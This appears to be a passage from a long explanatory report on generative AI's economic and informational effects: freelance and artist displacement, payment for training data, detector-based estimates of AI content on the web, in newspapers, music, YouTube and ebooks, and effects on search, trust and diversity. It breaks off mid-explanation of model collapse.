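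Artists' pay has held up better than many expected. Makridis (2025) concludes in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* that AI has so far changed which tasks artists do and hasn't caused immediate harm in the labor market. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* likewise reports no general collapse in artists' earnings, but suggests that the harm may appear first in hiring, contracts and bargaining power. Artists may also spend more time producing additional versions before their pay reflects the extra work.

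This is compatible with the losses on freelance platforms, because a salaried designer can keep the same pay while the employer stops commissioning outside illustrators. Average earnings can even rise if the lowest-paid artists leave the profession, because surveys of working artists no longer include them.

AI's effects depend on the kind of work as well as the occupation. Stephany (2026) argues in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* that freelancers with standardized skills are struggling, while those with complex expertise are using AI to offer more. Designing a logo for a new café, for example, takes standardized skills, while advising a restaurant chain on how to change its image without losing customers takes complex expertise.

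Translators faced this kind of competition before ChatGPT. Hui and colleagues cite research by Yilmaz and others, which found that Google's machine translation reduced translators' employment, especially for tasks with an analytical element.

The best measurements cover images and freelance writing, and we can learn little from them about musicians or advertising agency staff. Coca-Cola's AI Christmas film was made quickly, which suggests that production companies could lose many paid days even when clients still hire them, though one film can't show how common this is.

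About 12% of Japanese manga artists, illustrators and other creative professionals in an online survey said generative AI had reduced their income over the past year, and only 2.7% had lost more than half, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Many of those affected said clients wanted faster work for lower fees and often required them to use AI. Surveys can show how work is changing, but they can't measure how much of the change AI caused, since someone who loses a client can't always know why. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond.

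Forecasts are even weaker evidence. The World Economic Forum asked 1,000 employers about the next five years and ranked graphic design as the 11th fastest-declining job, according to Creative Boom's *It's official*. The Forum's previous report had described the profession as moderately growing. This shift in employers' expectations doesn't establish how many designers will lose their jobs.

### What AI can now replace

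The models behind the early estimates were far weaker than today's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how much has changed, using a test built from 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects include product design, architecture, game development, video and audio. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

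An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Trained evaluators compare the result with a human professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The AI passes if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. The main score is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

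The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 20.8%.

An AI that can complete 41% of such projects could account for a much smaller share of the money spent on them. The average project cost $633, more than three times the median, because a few were very expensive. If the AI completed only the cheapest 41%, its work would account for less than 14% of the total value. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that needed discussion with the client, so the score covers only part of what freelancers do.

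Clients also have to check the work, because they don't know in advance which projects the AI will get right. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, an AI attempt costs $10 and checking it costs $30. Trying AI first is worthwhile if:

success rate × $200 > $10 + $30

The break-even success rate is 20%. At 2.5%, a client who tried AI first would have lost $35 on average. At 41.3%, the client saves about $43, even though more than half of the projects still go to a freelancer. Demand for human work could therefore stay almost the same while AI's success rate rises from 2% to 15%, then fall sharply once it passes 20%. If checking cost $80, perhaps because the client needed an expert to spot the mistakes, the client would still do better to go straight to the freelancer.

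If every client tried AI first, freelancers would lose 41% of these commissions. Cheaper production would also make new projects worthwhile, but if AI completed the same share of those, the total number of projects would have to grow by about 70% for freelancers to get as many commissions as before. The stock-image market grew by more than 70%, and sales of human-made images still fell.

The early estimates of displacement are probably too low for today, at least for work that a client can specify in a brief and check quickly. They cover only the first few months, before most clients had changed their habits. Repeating the studies now could also underestimate displacement, because AI has spread to many of the occupations that served as comparison groups.

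Multiplying a 2% loss of jobs by the sixteenfold rise in the Remote Labor Index would be wrong, because some clients want a person who will take responsibility for the result or discuss it with them. Others want proof that they can use a picture legally, which Goldberg and Lam consider a main reason for buying stock images instead of generating them.

### Paying creators for training data

Image generators now compete with many of the people whose pictures were used to train them. One proposed remedy would require companies to pay creators for training data and to let creators opt out. The European Parliament addressed the issue in a March 2026 resolution. Shutterstock, a stock-image company, already shares some of its AI income with contributors.

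*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) finds, in an economic model, that paying creators for training data can raise their income but eliminate most of their sales.

In their model, a platform sells the work of two creators, here taken to be illustrators, alongside pictures from an AI image generator trained on the work of both. The example below uses their figures, scaled to 1,000 buyers who each want one picture. A picture that suits a buyer perfectly is worth $70 from the stronger illustrator and $40 from the weaker one. Its value falls the further the buyer's taste is from the illustrator's style. An AI picture is worth $55 to every buyer. The illustrators receive 30% of the price when their own pictures sell. If the law requires payment for training data, they also split 30% of the income from AI pictures equally.

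| | Before AI | AI without payment for data | AI with payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a human picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $55 | $55 |
| Human pictures sold | 550 | 398 | 75 |
| AI pictures sold | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker illustrator's income | $1,030 | $520 | $7,630 |
| Stronger illustrator's income | $3,510 | $3,680 | $9,040 |
| Platform's income | $10,590 | $42,890 | $38,890 |
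| Buyers' gain after paying | $9,810 | $6,210 | $280 |

If the platform doesn't pay for data, it has to protect some sales of human-made pictures. Staying on the platform costs the weaker illustrator about $520. If she earned less than that, she would leave and withdraw her pictures from the training data, which would ruin the AI product. The platform therefore keeps human-made pictures cheap enough for her to sell 49 of them.

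If she is paid a share of the AI income, it covers her costs many times over, so she stays even if nobody buys her pictures. The platform can then raise the price of human pictures to $62.50, which sends most buyers to the AI even though its pictures are no better or cheaper than before. The weaker illustrator sells nothing, and the stronger one sells 75 pictures.

In this example, both illustrators lose customers but gain income and end up much better off, so "displacement" in the title should not be taken to mean lost income. The buyers are worse off because human pictures cost more and the price of an AI picture equals its full value to them. The platform also earns less than it would without paying, so it would pay only if the law required it.

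The result depends on the illustrators' power to withdraw their training data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this power is weaker if the platform has permanent rights to old pictures. The platform would then have less reason to protect human sales in the first place, and payment would cause less additional displacement.

The result also depends on there being only two illustrators. In a market with thousands, losing one would barely affect the AI model's output, and an equal split of the AI income would leave each illustrator with much less. Illustrators might need to bargain as a group to have the power that each one has in this example.

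For payment to increase displacement, the AI also has to be easy enough to use. Luo and colleagues show that payment still has this effect when buyers need moderate effort to get the picture they want. In the example, the weaker illustrator starts selling again once that effort costs a buyer more than about $36, or two-thirds of what the AI picture is worth.

The rule for dividing the money matters less in the main version of the model. Paying each illustrator according to how much their work improves the AI moves money from the weaker illustrator to the stronger one but doesn't change sales. But if the weaker illustrator's pictures add very little to the AI's quality, her share may no longer cover her costs.

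In the model, the quality of each illustrator's work is fixed. Luo and colleagues leave open whether payment for training data would keep creators producing new work as AI improves and they lose their remaining sales.

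## How much of what people see is made by AI

Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports that in April 2026, 44% of the tracks uploaded each day to Deezer, a French streaming service, were AI-generated, but AI-generated music made up only 1% to 3% of what its users played.

People often confuse three quantities. The share produced is the fraction of new songs, articles or videos that are synthetic. The share recommended is the fraction of items shown in a feed, playlist or search page that are synthetic. The share of attention is the fraction of plays, views or time that synthetic items receive. Suppose people upload 1,000 videos, half of them made by AI, and a recommender system shows a viewer 100 of them, 20 of which are AI videos. If the viewer watches each AI video for 5 seconds and each of the others for 20 seconds, AI videos make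 up 50% of production, 20% of recommendations and about 6% of viewing time.

### How detectors and people classify content

Most text detectors work in one of two ways. Some, such as Pangram, are models trained on labeled examples of human and AI writing. Others measure how well a language model can predict the words, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human writing.

Epoch AI tested three commercial AI-text detectors, using the versions available in June 2026. The detectors caught almost everything that current AI models wrote from a short prompt. When the models had five passages by one author to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results. Two of the detectors flagged none of the human writing in the test, and the third flagged 4% of it.

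People can also learn to spot AI text. The experienced ChatGPT users in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) looked for signs such as stiff quotations and tidy, optimistic conclusions. Counts of AI videos often rely on people watching them and judging which are AI-made, and this gets harder as the models improve. Viewers can also mislabel other videos as AI-made, since crude computer animation for children existed before generative AI.

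A raw count therefore misses some AI items and includes some human ones. Let p be the true share of AI items, s the share of AI items that the detector catches, and q the share of human items that it wrongly flags. Then:

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × q

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

p = (flagged share − q) ÷ (s − q)

If a detector flags 20% of items, catches 90% of AI items and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the true share of AI items is (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 17.6%. Out of 1,000 items, the detector flags 159 of the 176 AI items and 41 of the 824 human ones.

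The correction depends on accurate error rates. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open version of Pangram's detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human text in a standard test. On English web pages from before 2022, which contain almost no AI text, it flagged 4.5%. On pages that combined English with another language, it flagged 28.5%, apparently because of site templates. In the example above, using 1% for q instead of 5% would raise the estimate from 17.6% to 21.3%.

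Even an accurate estimate of the total is little help in judging a single item, since a fifth of the flagged items in the example are human work. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and a detector can't establish whether that is true.

### Work written partly with AI

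The correction also assumes that every item was made either entirely by AI or entirely by a person. An AI draft that a reporter has half rewritten is a mix of the two, and detectors give different results on such work. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on texts that people had written with AI, which typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. The open Pangram detector flagged 94% of the texts, while Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is, flagged 34%.

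Estimates of how much online content is AI-generated can vary widely depending on how much AI content a page must contain to count. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, in which 74% of new web pages included some AI content. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026, counts only articles that are mainly AI-generated and puts the share at 50%. The two studies also sampled different pages, so the cut-off may not explain the whole gap.

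The detectors Graphite used rarely reported a mix of human and AI writing. Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9% of the articles, and GPTZero labeled 6.4% as mixed. Perhaps few writers combine their own work with AI's, but the detectors may also label edited AI drafts as entirely human or entirely AI. Graphite didn't test them on edited drafts.

### Web pages and articles

Estimates of how much online content AI generates vary widely, but the actual share is much lower than Europol once forecast. A 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

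Three of the main studies take their pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies much of the open web about once a month. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. Visokay and colleagues analyzed 5.1 million pages in all languages. Graphite used 55,400 English articles published between January 2020 and March 2026.

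| Source | What it counts | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, in any language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles written mainly by AI, early 2026 | 50% |
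| Ahrefs, cited in *DeGenTWeb* | New pages with any AI content, 2025 | 74% |

Much of the variation comes from the age of the pages. A crawl contains many pages that predate ChatGPT, so AI's share of the whole web is lower than its share of new pages. The 35% figure covers only pages that state a publication date in their code. Just 10% to 15% of pages do, and they aren't a random subset, as Pew Research Center notes in its methodology.

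The gap between 10% and 33% is harder to explain, because both figures cover English pages of any age and use the same open detector. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages, and corrected for AI text that the detector missed. They estimate that the detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if those short pages were included. Pew's 10% is below that range, although they write that the range "brackets" it, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

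Their estimate of 24% for all languages is also less certain than its 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests. When a detector flags more pages each year, AI text may be spreading, or the detector may be making more mistakes on newer human writing. Visokay and colleagues assume the detector's error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. When they let the false-alarm rate change gradually in a smaller trial, the final estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed.

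Detector error affects Graphite's 50% estimate less, at least on its own tests. Its three detectors wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed less than 2% of the articles that Graphite generated with recent models, so correcting for these errors hardly changes the estimate. Pangram and GPTZero missed 10% to 11% of Epoch AI's imitations. If real AI articles were as hard to detect as those, the true share would be about 55%.

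Graphite sells search marketing services, and the makers of all three detectors gave it access to their tools. In *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?*, GPTZero, one of those makers, describes the study as a partnership. Detector companies benefit when AI text seems to be everywhere, but Graphite's main finding is that the share of new articles written mainly by AI has been stable at around 50% since early 2025.

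Visokay and colleagues, by contrast, found that growth in AI's share of the web had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 since. If AI kept writing half of all new articles, its share of the web would keep rising, but that alone wouldn't make it rise faster. Much of the acceleration may come from pages that aren't articles. Nearly four-fifths of the increase since 2021 came from the sites with the fewest important links to them, which include the sites of hair salons, roofing contractors and dog walkers.

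### What readers and searchers find

AI text is less common on sites that people are more likely to reach. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. In the top group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group. The share was about 6% on .gov and .edu sites and 29.5% on .com sites.

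AI's share of top Google results was also far below its share of new articles, at about 14%. In a separate Graphite study, people had written 86% of the articles in those results and 82% of those that chatbots cited, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*. New articles compete with decades of older ones, nearly all written by people, and established sites tend to rank well, so the gap doesn't prove that Google ranks AI articles lower because of how they were made.

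Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human-written ones but hasn't measured it. DoubleVerify has figures on ad-funded slop sites, but they don't show what share of all reading goes to those sites. Google Discover may also differ from search, since it sent some of the French AI news sites many readers who hadn't searched for anything.

### Newspapers

The best figures for newspapers are more than a year old. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles published on the websites of 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram's commercial detector labeled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed, for a total of 9.1%.

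Some of the researchers work at Pangram. The team also ran 1,000 of the articles through GPTZero, 500 that Pangram had labeled human and 500 it had labeled AI. GPTZero agreed on 98% of the human-labeled articles but only 78% of the AI-labeled ones, a gap the researchers attribute to the detectors treating mixed text differently. If GPTZero is right about the other 22%, the 5.2% figure is somewhat too high.

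Newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 used AI in 1.7% of their articles, compared with 9.3% at smaller papers. The share of newspaper reading that involves AI is therefore probably below 9.1%. If large papers accounted for half of all reading, for example, the share would be about 5.5%.

AI use also varied by subject and language. Pangram flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish. Translation software doesn't seem to be the main reason, because translating a sample of English articles made Pangram less likely to flag them. At *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, AI appeared in 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles, and outside contributors wrote many of the flagged opinion pieces.

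### Music: many uploads, few listeners

Deezer received about 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and nearly 75,000 a day in April 2026. It identifies them with its own detector, so it can compare how many are uploaded with how often people play them across its entire service.

Deezer classified about 85% of the plays of AI tracks as fraudulent, meaning that someone had probably used bots to collect royalties, and it doesn't pay for those plays. If AI tracks account for 1% to 3% of all plays on Deezer and 15% of those are genuine, genuine listening to AI music makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays.

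Even so, AI tracks account for a minority of the fraud. Deezer considered 8% of all plays in 2025 fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. Fraudulent plays of AI tracks would be at most 2.6% of all plays, or about a third of the fraudulent ones.

AI tracks make up 44% of uploads but less than half a percent of genuine listening. That gap exaggerates how much listeners avoid AI music, because uploads are all new, while listeners can choose from decades of recordings. Most new human tracks probably get few plays too, so it would be fairer to compare AI and human tracks uploaded in the same week.

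Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists, according to AlternativeTo's *Deezer says 44% of daily uploads are AI-generated*. People who hear an AI song there have usually searched for it or followed a link. AI songs could make up a much larger share of listening on a service that recommended them freely.

### YouTube and a new account's feed

YouTube recommends AI-generated videos to people who have never asked for them. For its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools, opened a new account in 2025 and viewed the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. It classified 104 of them (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", its term for nonsensical, compulsive, low-quality videos. Brainrot is often but not always AI-generated, so the two percentages can't be added.

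These figures describe what YouTube recommended to one account, but Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* treats them as shares of all short videos on YouTube. Nobody outside the company knows what share of uploads is made by AI, so we can't tell whether the share of AI videos in the recommendations was higher or lower than the share in uploads.

The recommendations also seem to have changed during the test. None of the first 16 videos was AI-generated or brainrot. If a third of the videos had been brainrot throughout, the chance of seeing none in the first 16 would have been about one in 600. YouTube may show new accounts safe, popular videos first and then base its recommendations on viewing history. If a researcher lingers over a strange video to classify it, YouTube may count that as interest and recommend more like it.

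A new account shows what YouTube offers someone it knows little about, such as a new user or a child with a new tablet. Most people have watched YouTube for years, and their feeds reflect that history. Someone who always skips AI videos will probably see far fewer than 21%, while someone who often watches AI videos of talking cats may see many more. Finding the average would require the viewing records of a random sample of users.

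Kapwing also examined the 100 top trending channels in each country, 15,000 in all. It found 278 that posted only AI slop, according to Villpress. These made up less than 2% of the channels but had more than 63 billion views between them. We can't work out their share of viewing without the total for the other channels. Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey, had the most views, at 2.07 billion. Kapwing estimates that it earns $4.25 million a year, based on its views multiplied by an average rate and the assumption that YouTube pays the channel for them.

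### Children's videos

Arijeta Lajka of *The New York Times* reported the highest share of AI-generated videos among recommendations in an investigation published in March 2026. The newspaper reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children, according to The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026). Many came from channels that claimed to teach toddlers about animals or the alphabet. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg.

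The *Times* found that more than 40% of the Shorts recommended after watching popular children's channels such as CoComelon, Bluey and Ms. Rachel appeared to contain AI visuals, according to the summary in techyes' *YouTube's algorithm loves feeding AI slop to kids*. This is about twice Kapwing's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the *Times* counted any video that seemed to include AI visuals, and its reporters judged by eye.

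Starting from popular channels is more realistic than starting from an empty account, because many toddlers watch those channels, but this method still measures recommendations rather than viewing. The two may differ less for toddlers than for adults, since a two-year-old is less likely to skip a bad video. However, a parent may choose every video or turn Shorts off.

A researcher told Brookings (2026) that one research group asks parents of toddlers to copy the links to the YouTube videos their children have watched, then views the videos and codes them for quality. This method can show what children actually saw, though parents who volunteer may be unusually careful about what their children watch.

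## Effects on quality, search and trust

A fall in the average quality of novels, search results or news feeds isn't enough to show that users are worse off. Adding a million bad novels to Amazon lowers the average, but it harms readers only if the bad novels replace good ones, hide them or fool people into buying them.

### Books after language models

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) examines Amazon's whole ebook market. New English-language releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. From a random sample of about 331,000 books, Reimers and Waldfogel ran previews of 48,193 through Pangram's detector. It found AI text in hardly any books from before 2023, but in more than half of those released in 2025.

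The study measured a book's quality by the number of readers who rated it, projected to six years after release. That number closely tracks sales, so it measures appeal to buyers rather than literary merit. Books with AI text got 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month, and their average score was 0.2 stars lower. Readers' suspicion that a book was AI-generated may explain some of the difference in scores. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people gave identical paintings lower ratings when they thought AI had made them.

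As with songs, a large increase in new books can lower average quality and still add some good ones. Reimers and Waldfogel found signs of this. Each month's 200 most popular new books in a category were no better in faster-growing categories than in slower-growing ones, but the books ranked below the top 200 were better in the faster-growing categories.

To estimate what readers gained, they used a standard model of choice in which the benefit is proportional to:

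ln[1 + (Σ e^(δⱼ/(1 − σ)))^(1 − σ)]

Here δⱼ is the appeal of book j, inferred from its ratings, and the sum covers every book released that year. The 1 at the start represents the option of buying no book. The parameter σ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when readers treat books as closer substitutes. Including the AI books raised the benefit by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. With other plausible values of σ, the 2025 gain ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%.

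In this formula every extra book raises the estimate, even a bad one, so the estimate could never have been negative. The model also leaves out the time readers spend sorting through bad books, and it assumes people would have written the same books without AI. It therefore can't show whether the extra books make good ones harder to find.

In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel thought language models could eventually raise readers' benefit by a quarter to a half. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary published in May, put the gain at about 5% so far and 10% if releases stayed at their peak. It also reported that readers would have lost 13% if quality had fallen as it did but the number of books had not grown. These earlier versions compared all books from before and after language models arrived, whereas the 7.2% figure compares the 2025 market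 with and without its AI books.

AI books do badly mainly because weaker authors are more likely to use AI. In eight subcategories that Reimers and Waldfogel studied in full, AI books from 2023 got 89% fewer ratings than other books. Among books by the same author, the gap was only 35%. The 35% gap is the closest the study comes to a causal estimate, though authors may use AI mostly for the books they care about least.

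In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the full text of 14,419 self-published genre fiction books, such as romances and thrillers, released since January 2023. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles but only 12% of early sales. By the second quarter of 2026, they made up about 20% of current sales. None of the books disclosed the use of AI, so many buyers probably didn't know.

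In seven of eight genres, books released in 2025 without any AI text also earned less in their first three months than those released in 2023. The exception was fantasy and horror, the genre that AI reached last, where revenue per book rose 35%. This is consistent with AI books diluting the market, but the evidence is correlational, and human authors may also have released more books.

The study's figure of 38-fold growth in the catalog is misleading because the sample starts with no books in January 2023. Even if the same number of books had come out every quarter, the catalog would have grown 13-fold by March 2026.

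Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before language models have released more books since 2023. This is compatible with the fall in revenue per book, because authors can publish more books and earn less from each.

The evidence on images is closer to causal, because only some stock-image markets admitted AI images. Goldberg and Lam found that admitting them raised the quality and variety of the images on sale. But in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI assistance tempted many illustrators to stop early. In music, Deezer's figures show that people rarely play AI songs, but not whether those songs have made good music harder to find.

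### Search results crowded by AI pages

AI pages are now common in search results. In 2025, *DeGenTWeb* searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles and looked for websites written mostly by AI. About two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20 results. A 5.3% chance of each result coming from an AI site would be enough to produce that rate. But the count is a minimum, because the free detector used in the study misses text by the newest models.

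An earlier poster, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), suggested that search engines favor AI sites. It found that AI sites made up 9.8% of the sites in Bing's results but only 4.3% of a random sample of the web. But the random sample went back to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Among sites that first appeared in the archive in 2024 or 2025, the share was 10.1%, about the same as in Bing's results.

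Google seems to rank pages made mostly of AI text slightly lower. Law (2026), in *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, analyzed Google results from June 2026 for Ahrefs. Pages with at least 80% AI text made up 8.4% of first-place results and 11.7% of tenth-place results. Pages with little or moderate AI text appeared in search results two to three times as often as pages with a lot. Law warns that sites relying heavily on AI may also be newer or less established, so the difference doesn't prove that Google penalizes AI text.

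These studies count AI pages but don't test whether searchers get worse answers. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, came closer to testing this with an artificial search engine. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten real web pages, then added up to 20 pages that a small AI model wrote by combining the real ones. When AI pages made up 67% of the pool, they took about 80% of the top ten places. Another AI model answered the questions from those results, and its accuracy hardly changed, from 68.2% to 67.7% with a simple keyword ranker and from 68.4% to 70.2% with an AI ranker.

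Accuracy held up partly because the AI pages were correct more often than the real ones (67% vs. 52%). Each AI page combined several sources, so it could include a correct answer that some of the originals lacked. But the AI pages depended on those originals, and there would be nothing new to combine if people stopped publishing because nobody visited their pages.

Yu and colleagues also tested AI-generated pages with deliberately false names and numbers. The keyword ranker gave these pages 19% of the top ten places, while the AI ranker excluded almost all of them. Answer accuracy with the keyword ranker fell to 65.6%. This is causal evidence that large numbers of false pages can make answers worse, but the effect was small and the experiment used a laboratory search engine rather than Google or Bing.

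Chatbots that search the web also cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. AI-generated pages can be accurate, so this figure doesn't measure how often the chatbots mislead people.

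*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu and Iqbal, 2026) analyzed 98,020 claims from Google's AI summaries for trending searches in March and April 2026. The sites that Google cited were more credible than the others on the first page of results, but the cited pages didn't support 11% of the claims. The pages didn't mention most of the unsupported claims, so those claims could still have been true. Summaries with better sources were hardly any more faithful to those sources, so removing slop from the results would probably not solve this problem.

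A search company could test whether AI-generated pages harm searchers by removing those pages from the results of randomly chosen users and measuring how long those users take to find a correct answer.

### Visitors lost to AI answers

Publishers can lose readers to AI even when they aren't competing with slop. If Google's AI summary answers a question at the top of the page, the searcher may never click on the article that supplied the answer. These summaries are common enough for this to matter. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) reports that 57% of Google searches for the titles of 500 popular Reddit posts produced one.

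Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, got about 37% fewer visits from Google searches in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026). Those visits had already fallen about 23% the year before, so the company has lost roughly half of them in two years. Its material appeared in Google's AI answers about 2.7 billion times, close to ten times the number of clicks it received from Google Search. Many of those appearances would never have led to a click, so the ratio doesn't show how many visits the company lost because of AI answers.

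The company's revenue fell 5.6%, much less than its search traffic. At USA TODAY Co., the digital advertising that depends most on search visitors fell 32%. The company blamed fewer referrals from search, but also the loss of an advertising partner and a new Google rule against sites that interfere with the browser's back button.

These before-and-after figures don't isolate the effect of AI answers. Readers may also have moved to chatbots or social media, or Google may have changed its rankings. But AI answers could plausibly reduce site visits, and with them the income that pays for new reporting. Xu and Iqbal found that well over half of the pages cited in Google's AI summaries carry display ads, which earn nothing from a searcher who doesn't visit.

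### Belief and trust

A fake coup video got 12 million views, but view counts don't measure how many people believed it. To find out how AI content affects beliefs, researchers have to compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't.

The largest recent experiment tested a warning about AI pictures rather than exposure to slop. Working with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper, Campante, Durante and colleagues (*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, 2026) randomly assigned 17,199 readers to one of two picture quizzes in February and March 2025. One quiz asked readers to spot AI images in three pairs of pictures. The other asked where real news pictures had been taken.

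Readers asked to spot AI images got 28% of the answers right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, and only about 2% of them got all three right. The researchers wanted to show how hard the task was, so these pictures may have been harder than most. Failing to spot a fake picture also doesn't mean that readers would believe a false story attached to it.

The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, a moderate effect. It lowered their trust in news outlets and social media by only about 0.05 standard deviations, though Campante and colleagues reported 0.1 in an earlier version of their paper. Trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself fell by less than 1%.

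Readers who had taken the AI quiz nevertheless visited the newspaper about 2.5% more often over the next three days than those who had taken the other quiz, though the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly 5%. Among the roughly 6,000 people whose subscriptions the newspaper could track, about 2.9% of the AI group had canceled after five months, compared with 4.1% of the others, a difference of about 36 subscribers.

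Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable but does less damage to a careful newspaper than to its rivals. People therefore need the newspaper more, even though they trust it a little less. This explanation is plausible for existing subscribers, who made up 94% of the participants, but people who get their news from TikTok might respond by ignoring news altogether.

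The increase in concern may not last. In a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026, the quiz had no detectable effect on concern.

Suspicion of AI can also make people doubt genuine material. In a 2019 experiment described in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), people trusted online profiles less when they suspected that AI had written them, even though people had written every one. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* explains that this effect appears when people think they are reading a mix of human and AI writing. Social media feeds now contain such a mix, so the finding may matter more today. However, an experiment on profiles can't show how much people doubt true news.

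*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which 680 participants held three ten-minute online discussions, with various AI writing tools available in some of them. The tools led participants to post more but lowered the perceived quality and authenticity of the discussions, a decline that a platform measuring only activity would have missed.

Half an hour of discussion can't show whether people would eventually leave a platform with a lot of AI content. Sora lost half its daily users, but nobody randomly assigned people to a feed with less AI content, so the AI content may not have caused the loss. Only a long experiment inside a large platform could reliably measure how many people leave.

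### Does AI-assisted work become more alike?

AI can improve each piece of work while making the whole collection more repetitive. Suppose writers choose among 20 equally popular story ideas. Two random stories have a 5% chance of sharing an idea. If the writers all ask the same AI model for help, and it steers 60% of the stories towards three of the ideas, that chance rises to about 13%. Each writer may be pleased with the suggestion, and only someone who reads many of the stories will notice the repetition.

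Experiments in 2024 gave mixed results on novelty and diversity, according to Reimers and Waldfogel. In one of them, AI made each story more creative but the stories as a group less varied. This evidence is causal, but it covers short tasks with early models and doesn't show how much sameness remains when professionals choose their own tools and edit the results.

Chakrabarty and colleagues searched best-selling self-published novels for rare expressions from existing books, defined as those found in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the internet. Novels with substantial AI text contained more of these expressions than novels without AI text, and the AI novels with the most overlap tended to earn the most. This suggests that successful AI novels borrow distinctive language, but it doesn't prove that the borrowing made them sell or that AI novels resemble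 one another.

The stock-image study found more variety in images by one measure and more clustering by another. Both can be true if AI adds new kinds of pictures and then produces hundreds of near-copies of each. A buyer who needs an unusual picture would benefit from the new kinds, but someone scrolling through the results would mostly see near-copies.

### Model collapse

AI models learn largely from text on the web, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of web pages now contain AI text. If each model learns from the output of earlier ones, rare things can gradually disappear:

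1. People write about a rare subject, such as a regional dialect, in one text out of every 1,000. The first model learns to do the same.
2. This model writes 1,000 texts. The chance that none of them covers the dialect is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.
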